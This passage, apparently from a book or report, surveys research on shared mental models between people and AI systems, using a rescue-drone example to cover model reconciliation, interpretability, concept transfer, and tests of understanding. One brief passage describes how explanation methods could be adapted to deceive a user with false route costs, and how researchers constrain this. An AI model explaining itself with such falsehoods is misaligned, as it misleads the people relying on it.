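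Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives anywhere, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks its arm before driving. The smallest complete explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. The robot doesn't have to mention its torso, because tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

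### Three routes to the same room

Suppose that three corridors lead to a room where someone is calling for help. Ines thinks the north, south and west routes cost 3, 5 and 7 minutes, so she expects the drone to go north. The drone knows that north is blocked and that the other two cost 8 and 9, and it goes south. Its model differs from hers in three facts, so there are eight things it could tell her:

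| What the drone tells Ines | North | South | West | Best route in her model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 | 5 | 7 | North |
| South costs 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | North |
| West costs 9 | 3 | 5 | 9 | North |
| South costs 8, west costs 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 | North |
| North is blocked | blocked | 5 | 7 | South |
| North is blocked, south costs 8 | blocked | 8 | 7 | West |
| North is blocked, west costs 9 | blocked | 5 | 9 | South |
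| All three facts | blocked | 8 | 9 | South |

"North is blocked" is the smallest complete explanation. But suppose Ines later walks the south corridor and finds that it costs 8. She still believes that west costs 7, so she now thinks the drone should have gone west, even though what the drone told her and what she learned were both true.

An explanation that can't be overturned in this way is called monotonic. The plan must remain the lowest-cost plan in the person's model no matter which of the remaining differences she discovers later. "North is blocked, and west costs 9" is monotonic. The only difference left is the cost of the south route, and when she learns that it is 8 rather than 5, south still costs less than west. The guarantee covers only facts already in the drone's model. If an aftershock makes the south corridor slower than the west one, the explanation no longer holds, but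 then the drone should change its route anyway.

The table also shows that a longer explanation isn't always better. If the drone says "north is blocked" and adds the true cost of its own route, Ines concludes that it should have gone west.

The Fetch robot's explanation has the same weakness. If the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, she will expect the robot to crouch as a separate step. The smallest monotonic explanation is that tucking lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso. This doesn't contain the original explanation at all, so the robot can't always start with the short version and add to it as needed.

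Even after the monotonic explanation, Ines still wrongly thinks the south route takes 5 minutes, so if she plans to meet the drone at the room, she will arrive three minutes early. Model reconciliation selects the facts that make the drone's choice look sensible, and these may not be the facts she needs for her own plans.

The method is also easy to adapt for deception. "South costs 2" would make the drone's route look best in one sentence, without mentioning the blockage. Chakraborti and colleagues prevent this by allowing only changes that bring the partner's model closer to the system's own, and they note that without this restriction a system could generate explanations that contradict its own model.

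### Where the method breaks down

The 2017 paper assumes that the system has been given the person's model, in the same format as its own, and that the person can plan as well as the system can. In practice the system has to estimate the model, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the drone's estimate is wrong and Ines thinks the west route costs 4. When the drone tells her that north is blocked, she decides that west is best, while the drone calculates that its explanation was sufficient.

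Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a system could consider several possible models of the person and narrow them down through dialogue. If the drone assigns a 30 percent chance that Ines puts the west route at 4 and a 70 percent chance that she puts it at 7, the explanation "north is blocked" has a 70 percent chance of working. With "west costs 9" added, it works in both cases. By the earlier rule for messages, the extra sentence is worth saying if 0.3 × L > c.

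But the drone can only allow for mistakes it has considered. If Ines knows of a service stair that is missing from its estimate of her model, no statement about the three corridors will persuade her. The drone would do better to ask which way she would go. Ines may also be right. If a crew has cleared the north corridor since the drone flew past, reconciliation as described would replace her true belief with a false one. The paper allows the person to negotiate and change the system's model instead, but it doesn't work out how.

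Even a correct estimate of the partner's model doesn't determine which explanation to give. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up with the same main title, notes that people's preferences and the way they take in explanations are hard to account for. Several explanations may also share the same minimal size. The theory treats these as equal, but according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some more than others.

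The search for an explanation also slows down as the models differ more. With k differences there are 2ᵏ sets of facts to consider, so three differences give eight sets and ten give 1,024. In one block-stacking problem, the program took 18 seconds to find the smallest complete explanation when the models had three differences, and almost two hours when they had ten. These times are from a 2017 computer. Faster hardware would shorten them, but the number of sets would still double with each added difference. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a quicker version, which replaces the search for an optimal plan with a few simple checks. It usually found explanations of the same size, but it can't guarantee that they are complete.

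How much the method shortens an explanation depends on the problem. In the block problems with ten differences, two or three facts made a complete explanation. In some delivery problems with five differences, the system had to mention four or all five. The tests used no human participants and simulated the person by deleting random parts of the planner's model. Real people's mistakes are probably less random.

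The most serious limitation today is that many AI systems have no explicit model to compare. A drone that learned to navigate by trial and error may contain millions of numerical weights but no entry for the cost of the west corridor. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that the internal representations of such systems may not translate directly into human vocabulary. One remedy they mention is to train the system to explain its reasons in a vocabulary agreed with people. This works as long as that vocabulary has a term for what the system responds to.

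### Letting the conversation find the differences

A system that can hold a conversation doesn't need a complete model of the person in advance. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should help people understand it the way a good teacher would. They call this agentic interpretability and define it by three features:

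- The model takes the initiative, for example by clarifying something the person hasn't asked about.
- Understanding develops over several turns.
- The model forms a mental model of the person's knowledge and confusions and uses it to help the person form a better mental model of the system.

They contrast it with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers open up a system and examine its parts.

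In the corridor example, the drone might say that north is blocked, hear Ines ask "So why not west?", and infer that she underestimates the cost of the west route. It would then tell her the actual cost. Ines would learn the same two facts as from the monotonic explanation, but the drone would not have to search through eight possibilities. The drone cannot be sure it has covered everything, because Ines may have another doubt that she didn't mention.

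Kim and colleagues define a model of the user broadly. If a person mentions that they don't know about gravitational waves and the system later takes this into account, the system already has an implicit mental model of that person. Any assistant that uses earlier messages would qualify to some extent. Kim and colleagues also mention explicit models, in which the system keeps an organized record of what the user knows and where they are confused. An advantage of an explicit record is that the user can check and correct it.

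Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete explanation, because it covers only what comes up. It also depends on the system's cooperation, so they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses in which a system might be deceptive. They think the two approaches could be combined. Researchers could question a model while switching parts of it on and off, and check whether its answers fit those changes.

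Even a cooperative system may lack information about why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues compare such a system to a native speaker who produces correct sentences but struggles to teach the rules behind them. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds the problem of faithfulness: a fluent rationale may not match the computation that produced the answer. A model of the user can help, but it may also change the system's behavior toward that person in subtle and unwanted ways.

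These conversations are also hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of the method. Two people who start with the same question may get quite different explanations, and nobody can rerun a conversation with one thing changed. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models as stand-ins for people during development. This is cheap, but it tests whether a method teaches a language model, and they accept that the final test has to involve people. To make results easier to share and dispute, they also suggest having the system write a report at the end of the conversation, like the minutes of a meeting. This is still a proposal, illustrated with hypothetical examples.

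### Talking after the mission

Long conversations don't suit a search in progress, but the team could hold them afterwards. Armed forces already do this in after-action reviews, in which a team goes through recordings of a mission to find out what went wrong. The team typically asks whether each error was in perception, decision-making or execution. If a drone flew past a survivor, for example, the team would ask whether it failed to detect him, detected him but gave him low priority, or tried to turn and couldn't.

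*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for reviewing how a person and an AI agent worked together. The two have 15 minutes to build a house in the video game Minecraft. The agent can gather materials and make tools, but it can't place blocks, so it needs the person to build the house. The software records video from both points of view and from above, along with each one's position, possessions and actions. Afterwards the person can replay any moment and question GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, which answers from the logs and a written description of the agent.

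One of the two agents provided follows a decision tree, a fixed set of branching rules. The software records which branch was active at each event, so an answer about this agent can draw on the rule it actually followed. The other agent uses a language model to choose its actions, so a log of those actions may be much less useful for explaining why it chose them.

The weakness of this arrangement is that GPT-4 wasn't the agent that acted, so it has to reconstruct the agent's reasons from records. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which language models explained a robot's behavior from its logs. A user study in one found the explanations clear but not consistently accurate, and the other also had serious problems with accuracy. Current models would probably misread fewer logs, but they still couldn't recover a reason that the log doesn't contain.

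A review can only help on the next mission, so testing it requires several rounds of work and review with the same people. That is part of why Gu and colleagues built a testbed that runs in a web browser. The review also doesn't need a good estimate of the person's beliefs in advance, because after watching both recordings, Ines knows what surprised her and can ask about it.

### Concepts with no human word

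So far, Ines and the drone have shared concepts, such as "blocked", but not the same facts. A system that learned from its own experience may act on patterns that nobody has named. Explaining those patterns takes more than finding the gap in the listener's knowledge.

Chess is a good test because programs play it much better than people, and experts can check whether they themselves have learned something. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, and teach them to four grandmasters. All four were current or former world champions in some form of the game.

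They looked for a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. At each position, the network's units have activation values, which form a long list of numbers, z. AlphaZero compares possible lines of play, so the researchers could contrast the line it chose (z⁺) with a worse line it had considered (z⁻). They then searched for a list of weights v, as small as possible in total size, such that

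v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t.

If v satisfies this, it picks out something consistently stronger in the chosen line, which might be a plan such as gaining space on both sides of the board. For plans that avoid something, the inequality was reversed.

The researchers filtered the directions for concepts that were both teachable and new to people. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and checked whether its play on new examples improved. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new to people, they compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reconstruct it, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games did better. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

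Each grandmaster then solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
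| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent), where solving a puzzle meant choosing AlphaZero's move. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black can drive it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster studying the puzzle would have put it in the first place. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the position of Black's king and lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination was unfamiliar. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two.

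The result is impressive for such a short lesson, but the evidence is thin. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than the published figure implies.

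The grandmasters may also have learned simply to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider this but think it less likely for players who look for unusual ideas all the time. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have tested this. The researchers made such a comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions, but not for the grandmasters. The scores may also not reflect everything the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 version of the paper, reports that in the final round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another.

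The teaching depended heavily on who the students were. The researchers chose grandmasters because the concepts were probably just beyond what they already knew, while most players would have had no chance of learning them. AlphaZero had no model of any of the grandmasters, and the test of teachability used another network as the student. Among the four champions, one solved five more puzzles after the teaching and another solved one more, but they studied different concepts, so it is hard to say why their gains differed.

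### Inventing the words

Examples were enough for the grandmasters, but a team also needs a quick way to refer to a concept. Suppose the drone has learned to avoid floors with a particular combination of sag, dampness and sound that no engineer has described. If it calls them "unsafe", Ines will think of floors that can't carry her weight, which may not be what the drone detects.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues for inventing new words in such cases, because a familiar word encourages people to assume that the machine's concept is the same as theirs. One example is a unit in an OpenAI network that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would have reminded people that the match was only partial. It would also have been short enough to use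 in a sentence, unlike a paragraph of description or a diagram of the network.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe anything if one uses enough of them, but argue that people would find it hard to talk about houses if they had to define "house" every time. They also disagree with the objection that people's and machines' concepts will converge as models improve. They expect the gap to widen because a machine that plays or reasons better than people will have concepts that people lack.

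One way to add a word to a language model is to give the word a new vocabulary entry and train only the numbers that represent this entry. The training data consist of prompts containing the word, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred answers more likely. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

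They tried this with Gemma, a small Google model. One new word stood for variety. Without it, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 9, and even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen target. With the word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chance of finding the target rose sharply. Another word made Gemma much more likely to write answers of a requested length.

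In both of these cases, the machine learned a person's concept. Only one experiment tried to teach people a concept from the machine. The researchers trained a word on answers that Gemma had rated highly, then asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense or "extremely not" good. Gemma rated the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. The good answers tended to be effusive, and a bad one was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, though the difference in scores is small and the concept isn't very alien.

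A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, asked models to describe what their new words meant. The researchers tested each description by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and checking whether it had the same effect on the model. Some descriptions passed this test even though a human reader would see no connection between them and the word. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms. A person learns nothing from such a description, so the drone's word for a dangerous floor would also need a test on Ines. She could look at floors she hasn't seen before and predict which ones the drone would avoid.

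### Sharing in the other direction

All these methods mainly improve the person's model of the machine. Lindley and colleagues object that explainable AI is often one-sided, because the person learns about the system while the system keeps no model of the person. In a team, the drone also has to anticipate Ines.

Model reconciliation and agentic interpretability partly escape the objection, since both give the system a model of the person, but they use it to decide what to tell her. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that a system needs two models: one of what the person thinks the system is doing, which helps it explain itself, and one of the person's own task and goals, which helps it anticipate what she will need. A drone's model could capture exactly what Ines has misunderstood about its route without including the fact that she is about to carry an injured man down the same corridor.

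The drone could learn some of this by watching her. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Ines has already heard about the blocked north corridor. If she has, she will almost certainly head south (say 90 percent). If she hasn't, there is only a 5 percent chance that she will. When the drone sees her turn south, the probability that she knows becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.82,

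so it probably doesn't need to tell her. Lindley and colleagues cite work by Seo and colleagues (2021), who used this kind of reasoning in simulated healthcare to infer from people's actions where teammates' models disagreed. It requires knowing fairly well how people behave when they hold each belief, which is easier in a simulation than in a collapsed building.

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested mutual theory of mind, in which each partner works out what the other believes and intends. People worked with an agent driven by a language model on a real-time task in a shared workspace. The researchers compared agents with and without a theory-of-mind component and varied how the person and the agent could communicate.

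The agent's theory of mind did not significantly affect the team's performance, but it helped people understand the agent and made them feel that it understood them. Two-way communication lowered performance, and most participants thought talking to the agent added to their burden.

This is evidence against the simple idea that a team will do better if both sides explain themselves, but it doesn't show that a system gains nothing from knowing about its partner. The work was fast, so every message took attention away from it, and the language models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. A better model might infer more from what people do and need fewer messages, though people would still need time to read and write the rest. Feeling understood is also a doubtful benefit by itself. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions, people who felt better understood accepted more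 of the assistant's flawed answers.

The result supports moving some of the exchange to a time when it doesn't interrupt the work. After a search, Ines could tell the drone which messages distracted her and that she wants none while she is on a ladder. This would take a minute or two in the evening, but it would help only if the drone's software can store what she says and use it the next day.

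## What counts as understanding a system

Researchers develop these methods to help people understand AI systems, so they need a way to tell whether someone like Ines understands the drone better afterwards. Researchers disagree about what to test. Someone can feel that they understand a system but be unable to predict what it will do, or predict it correctly for months without being able to say how it works.

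### What the words describe

Researchers call the goal of helping people understand a system interpretability, transparency, explainability, intelligibility or understandability, and often define one of these words using another. Merry and colleagues found that one comprehensive review of the field treats "interpretability" as another name for "comprehensibility" and explains both with "understandable", which it never defines. It helps to have separate words for the system, the messages it produces and what a person has understood.

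| Word | What it usually describes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable | The system: people could follow its computations | The drone chooses routes by a short list of rules |
| Transparent | The system or its display: its state and plans are visible | The drone's battery level and next stop appear on Ines's tablet |
| Explainable | The system and its messages: some method produces reasons for what it does | The drone can report why it skipped a room |
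| Intelligible, comprehensible, understandable | A relation between the system and a person | The rules make sense to an engineer but not to Paul |
| Understood | A person's grasp | Ines knows which rooms the drone will skip |

Not everyone follows this usage. Hase and Bansal (2020) report in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a model interpretable only if people can directly understand its computations, because an explanation added afterwards may be a misleading approximation. Hase and Bansal themselves use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. The National Academies committee adopts a definition of transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system", so transparency depends on the people using the system as well as on its display.

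What counts as understanding a system depends on the person and their purpose. Marta, the engineer who wrote the drone's navigation software, needs to know which part to change when it keeps hitting door frames. Ines needs to know whether to follow it down a corridor. A survivor who sees it fly in needs to know only that it won't hurt her and that help is coming.

Merry and colleagues give the example of charts in a New Zealand handbook that doctors can use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other facts. The charts give the risk as a range, such as 2.5 to 5 percent, and summarize a statistical model without showing its formula. They may be all a doctor needs to advise a patient, but a regulator checking the model for discrimination might need the model itself.

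### Seeing the internals

People may not understand a system even if they can inspect all of it, contrary to one proposal. Merry and colleagues give the example of a regression model with 10,000 terms and many complex interactions. A trained statistician could read every term and still make little sense of the whole. Similarly, anyone can download an open-weight language model and look at its billions of numbers, but they won't learn from them how the model will answer a question.

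Even readable code may not be enough to predict what a system will do. Marta knows that the drone turns around when its distance sensor reads less than half a meter. One day it turns around in an empty corridor because dust from a falling slab has reflected the sensor's light. In the earlier notation, where the drone's action is a = f(x), Marta knew f but didn't anticipate x. Ines has never seen the code, but she has watched this happen twice and expects it the next time a slab falls. Marta needs the code to fix the problem, but it didn't help her foresee it.

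### The feeling of understanding

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, distinguish the goodness of an explanation, the user's satisfaction with it and the user's mental model. Independent judges can assess goodness with a checklist, without seeing anyone use the explanation. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand. Researchers have to test the mental model separately, because users may be wrong about how much they understand.

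Hoffman and colleagues tested their satisfaction questionnaire by having eight volunteers rate explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. Good explanations scored 43 points on average and bad ones 30, a large difference that was only marginally significant with so few raters. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some mistakes, so the test doesn't show that people would give a low score to a detailed, well-written explanation that is false, which a language model can easily produce.

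People also tend to overrate their understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite psychological research in which people overestimated how well they understood complex causal systems. Asking them to spell out what they knew could correct this. Something similar seems to happen with explainable AI. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users rated their understanding lower after taking a test of their mental model. Suppose the drone explains that it skipped a bathroom because the doorway was too narrow. Ines may think she knows when it will skip a room, until Paul asks about a doorway 70 centimeters wide and she realizes she doesn't know what counts as narrow.

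A feeling of understanding can also stop people from asking more questions. Hoffman and colleagues warn that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model, for example by overwhelming people with detail or making it hard to ask questions.

### Describing how it works

A stricter test is to have people show what they know. They can draw a diagram, explain the system in their own words, look for mistakes the researcher has planted in an explanation, or compare their account with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an expert's explanation of cruise control that contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. A user's score is the share of these that also appear in their own explanation.

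Kaur, Williams and Lasecki (2019), in *Building Shared Mental Models between Humans and AI for Effective Collaboration*, proposed a similar method for AI systems but had not yet tried it. People would work with a system whose rule the researchers had set, then describe how it behaved. The researchers would compare these descriptions with the rule, which would also show what kinds of mistakes people make.

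People can describe a system well without being able to predict or operate it, and vice versa. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which the quality of people's diagrams didn't match how well they predicted, and a 1984 study of a simulated industrial process that people could control well with limited or even incorrect understanding. Ines might recite the manual without being able to tell whether the drone will fit through the next door, or predict the drone well without being able to say how.

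Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Is a Process* that no single test is enough, because people and machines can pass a test without having the knowledge it is meant to measure. They recommend giving a series of tests and paying particular attention to failures, the way a teacher asks a student to explain a wrong answer. This is good advice, but they also insist that the tests use natural language, which seems too strict for a team. If Ines waits at the foot of the stairs because she expects the drone to turn around, her waiting is evidence of what she understands, even if she says nothing.

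### Predicting what it will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict what a system will do on a new input. Researchers test it in two ways. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the output. For example, Ines might look at a photograph of a room and predict whether the drone would enter. In counterfactual simulation, she sees what the drone did in one case, then predicts what it would have done if something had been different, such as the width of the door.

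It is easy to overestimate simulatability. If a system is right 83 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, people who know the right answers can predict 83 percent of its outputs without knowing anything about the system. Explanations can also give the output away. What researchers want to measure is the gain from explanations:

gain = P(correct prediction with explanations) − P(correct prediction without them).

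Hase and Bansal designed the first experiments to isolate this gain. In their forward test, students saw 16 examples of a system's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made their predictions again. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the outputs for altered inputs, first without and then with explanations of the original outputs. Right and wrong outputs were equally common in the forward test, so knowing the right answers didn't help students predict them. The data included 2,166 predictions from 39 tests.

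One system judged whether movie reviews were positive, and the other judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists the features that mattered most near a given input, with weights.
- Anchor gives a rule that makes the output very likely whenever the rule applies.
- Prototype shows the most similar known case.
- Decision Boundary shows small changes that would reverse the output.
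- Composite combines the other four.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". The gains are in percentage points.

| Explanation | Gain, reviews | Rating, reviews | Gain, incomes | Rating, incomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.0 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
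| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 5.1 |

Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 63 percent of the outputs for reviews and 71 percent for incomes. The gains from explanations have margins of error of roughly 9 to 13 points, and only LIME's gain on incomes is clearly above zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of test, Prototype gave a clear gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation, but no method clearly helped in forward simulation. These are two positive results from 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one if no explanation had any effect.

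Students' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations improved their predictions. Composite explanations were among the highest rated but hardly improved predictions about incomes. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict correctly after seeing it, although their data can't rule out a modest relationship.

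One of their failures shows why a correct explanation may not help. The system had classified a review as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The altered review had "teary" instead, among other changes, and the system classified it as negative. Anchor had identified a sufficient condition for the positive output, but to predict what would happen without "bittersweet", the students needed to know whether the word was necessary. After seeing explanations, they got only 7 of 13 predictions for this review right. Similarly, if the drone reports that it turns back whenever the floor sags, Ines still doesn't know what it will do on a level floor.

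Hase and Bansal's systems were small classifiers, so their results are weak evidence about today's AI. Researchers now apply the same kind of test to language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare two kinds of explanation: a description in words of which parts of the input mattered, and the model's own account of its reasons. It lists several other simulation studies from 2025 and 2026. A language model can give different answers to the same question. If its most common answer appears 80 percent of the time, nobody can expect to predict more than 80 percent of its answers to that question, however well they understand the model.

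Some researchers replace the human participants with a program, which is faster. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes training a program to make the predictions from the explanations, then checking whether it does well with the same explanations as people do, using Hase and Bansal's results as one of the comparisons. Such a program can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, but it can't replace those tests, because it may be able to use an explanation that means nothing to a person, as with the machine-only synonyms for new words.

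People can make accurate predictions out of habit, without understanding the system. Suppose the drone has left after about twenty minutes every day for a month, and Ines can predict its departure to within a minute. On the first freezing morning, the cold drains the battery faster and the drone leaves after twelve minutes, while she is halfway down a dark staircase. She would have passed any test based on the previous month. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. If Ines had answered "because it always leaves then", Paul could have asked her what would make it leave earlier.

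### Knowing when it will be wrong

Ines also needs to know when to doubt what the drone reports. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define a system's error boundary as the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Its decision boundary, by contrast, separates inputs that get different outputs. The drone's decision boundary might separate the rooms it reports as empty from those it reports as occupied, while its error boundary separates accurate reports from false ones.

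A function m(x′) can represent a person's mental model of the error boundary by assigning "trust" or "don't trust" to each case. Here x′ is what the person can observe, which may differ from what the system receives. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his pills, but the records available to the AI don't show it. Researchers can test how often the person trusts the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

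Bansal and colleagues tested how easily people learn an error boundary. Online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. They couldn't learn to spot defects themselves, because the experimenters had chosen the right answers at random. They could accept Marvin's advice or press a button that computed the correct answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. To earn much, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

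One worker's record shows how this happened. Marvin was wrong about all small circles. The worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones and learned to override it on those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, she seems to have realized that color didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes before round 45.

Workers scored higher when the boundary of Marvin's errors was simple. They did better when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally did worse when the objects had more features. For a given number of features, however, they did better when more conditions had to hold for Marvin to fail, because this made its errors more specific.

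Learning was also harder when Marvin's errors were less consistent. In some versions, Marvin was always right outside the problem area but only sometimes wrong inside it, and the share of workers who made the correct choice still rose over time to 100 percent. When Marvin was wrong 85 percent of the time inside the area and 15 percent of the time outside it, the share of correct choices stayed near 50 percent, although workers who knew the rule could have been right at least 85 percent of the time.

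Some of this may have been reasonable caution, since accepting advice outside the area now earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average. Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless participants. Doing so may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn, so the results probably make learning look easier than it is.

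Language models may have error boundaries that are even harder for people to learn. In the puzzle research described earlier, models made more mistakes when a puzzle had extra look-alike pieces, but they also made mistakes without those pieces, so a person who noticed the pattern would still often be surprised. Little research has examined how different patterns of errors affect people, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026).

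Users can learn about some of a system's weaknesses before they encounter them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. Marta could tell Ines that the drone often mistakes reflections in mirrors for people. But developers can describe only the weaknesses they have found. The National Academies committee also wants displays to show when a system is at or near its limits, but notes that this is particularly hard when the system can't detect those limits.

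The error boundary is most useful for systems that give advice and helps Ines less with a partner that acts. Even if she knows that the drone misjudges mirrors, she doesn't know whether it will hover in front of one or fly into it. The drone may also be right to leave when its battery runs low, but she will still be in the dark.

### When a better system makes the team worse

An update can make a person's knowledge of the error boundary wrong. Suppose the drone checks 100 rooms for survivors. It is wrong about the 20 rooms with mirrors and right about the other 80. Ines has learned this, so she checks the rooms with mirrors herself and relies on the drone for the rest. Marta then installs an update that makes the drone right about 90 rooms. What happens next depends on where the remaining ten errors are:

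| | Before the update | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in rooms with mirrors | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Errors in other rooms | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total the drone gets right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Errors that Ines misses | 0 | 0 | 10 |

After the incompatible update, the drone is more accurate but the team makes ten mistakes where it used to make none. Ines is still checking rooms with mirrors, which no longer need it, and trusting the drone in rooms where it has started to fail. Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

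cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

The compatible update scores 80/80, or 100 percent, and the incompatible one 70/80, or 87.5 percent.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports an experiment on this using the same assembly-line platform. After people had learned when the AI was wrong, the researchers updated it to be more accurate. For one group the error boundary stayed the same, for another it changed in a compatible way, and for a third the update introduced new kinds of errors. Compatible updates improved team performance, while incompatible ones reduced it despite the AI's greater accuracy. Performance later stabilized, which suggests the harm came at least partly from having to relearn the system, but in a search people could die before Ines had learned the new error boundary.

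When developers retrain a system, they can reduce the problem by penalizing new errors on cases the old version got right. The 2019 paper simulated such updates in three high-stakes areas and found that developers could trade some accuracy for compatibility. Where that isn't worthwhile, they could at least tell users what has changed.

The same thing could happen with language models. In the puzzle research, GPT-5.5 placed more pieces correctly from images than GPT-5 did, but it asked for clarification much less often. Someone who had learned to assume an instruction was clear when GPT-5 asked no questions might rely too much on that assumption with GPT-5.5. The puzzle studies didn't test whether people do this.

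### Intervening and succeeding together

Another possible test of understanding is whether a person can correct or redirect the system. A researcher could stage a failure and see whether Ines notices it, chooses a suitable command and gives it in time. But someone can have control without understanding. Paul may have a button that always brings the drone back to him but not know when he should press it.

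To intervene well, a person has to predict how the system will respond. If the drone does not hold its position on command when its battery is below 10 percent, Ines needs to know this before she relies on the command. Predicting the response is also counterfactual simulation, but here Ines makes the change herself.

Team performance is worth measuring alongside these tests, but it doesn't show whether anyone understands the system. Shymanski et al. report that Buçinca and colleagues favor measuring performance instead, because neither users' opinions nor tests of their mental models predict well how much explanations help a team. But if the drone is right 95 percent of the time, Ines can match that by always agreeing with it. A team can also fail for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as a broken rotor. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, therefore keeps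 users' knowledge separate from performance. It also recommends measuring the AI's own performance separately from the joint result, so that researchers notice if a system became less capable as it was made explainable.

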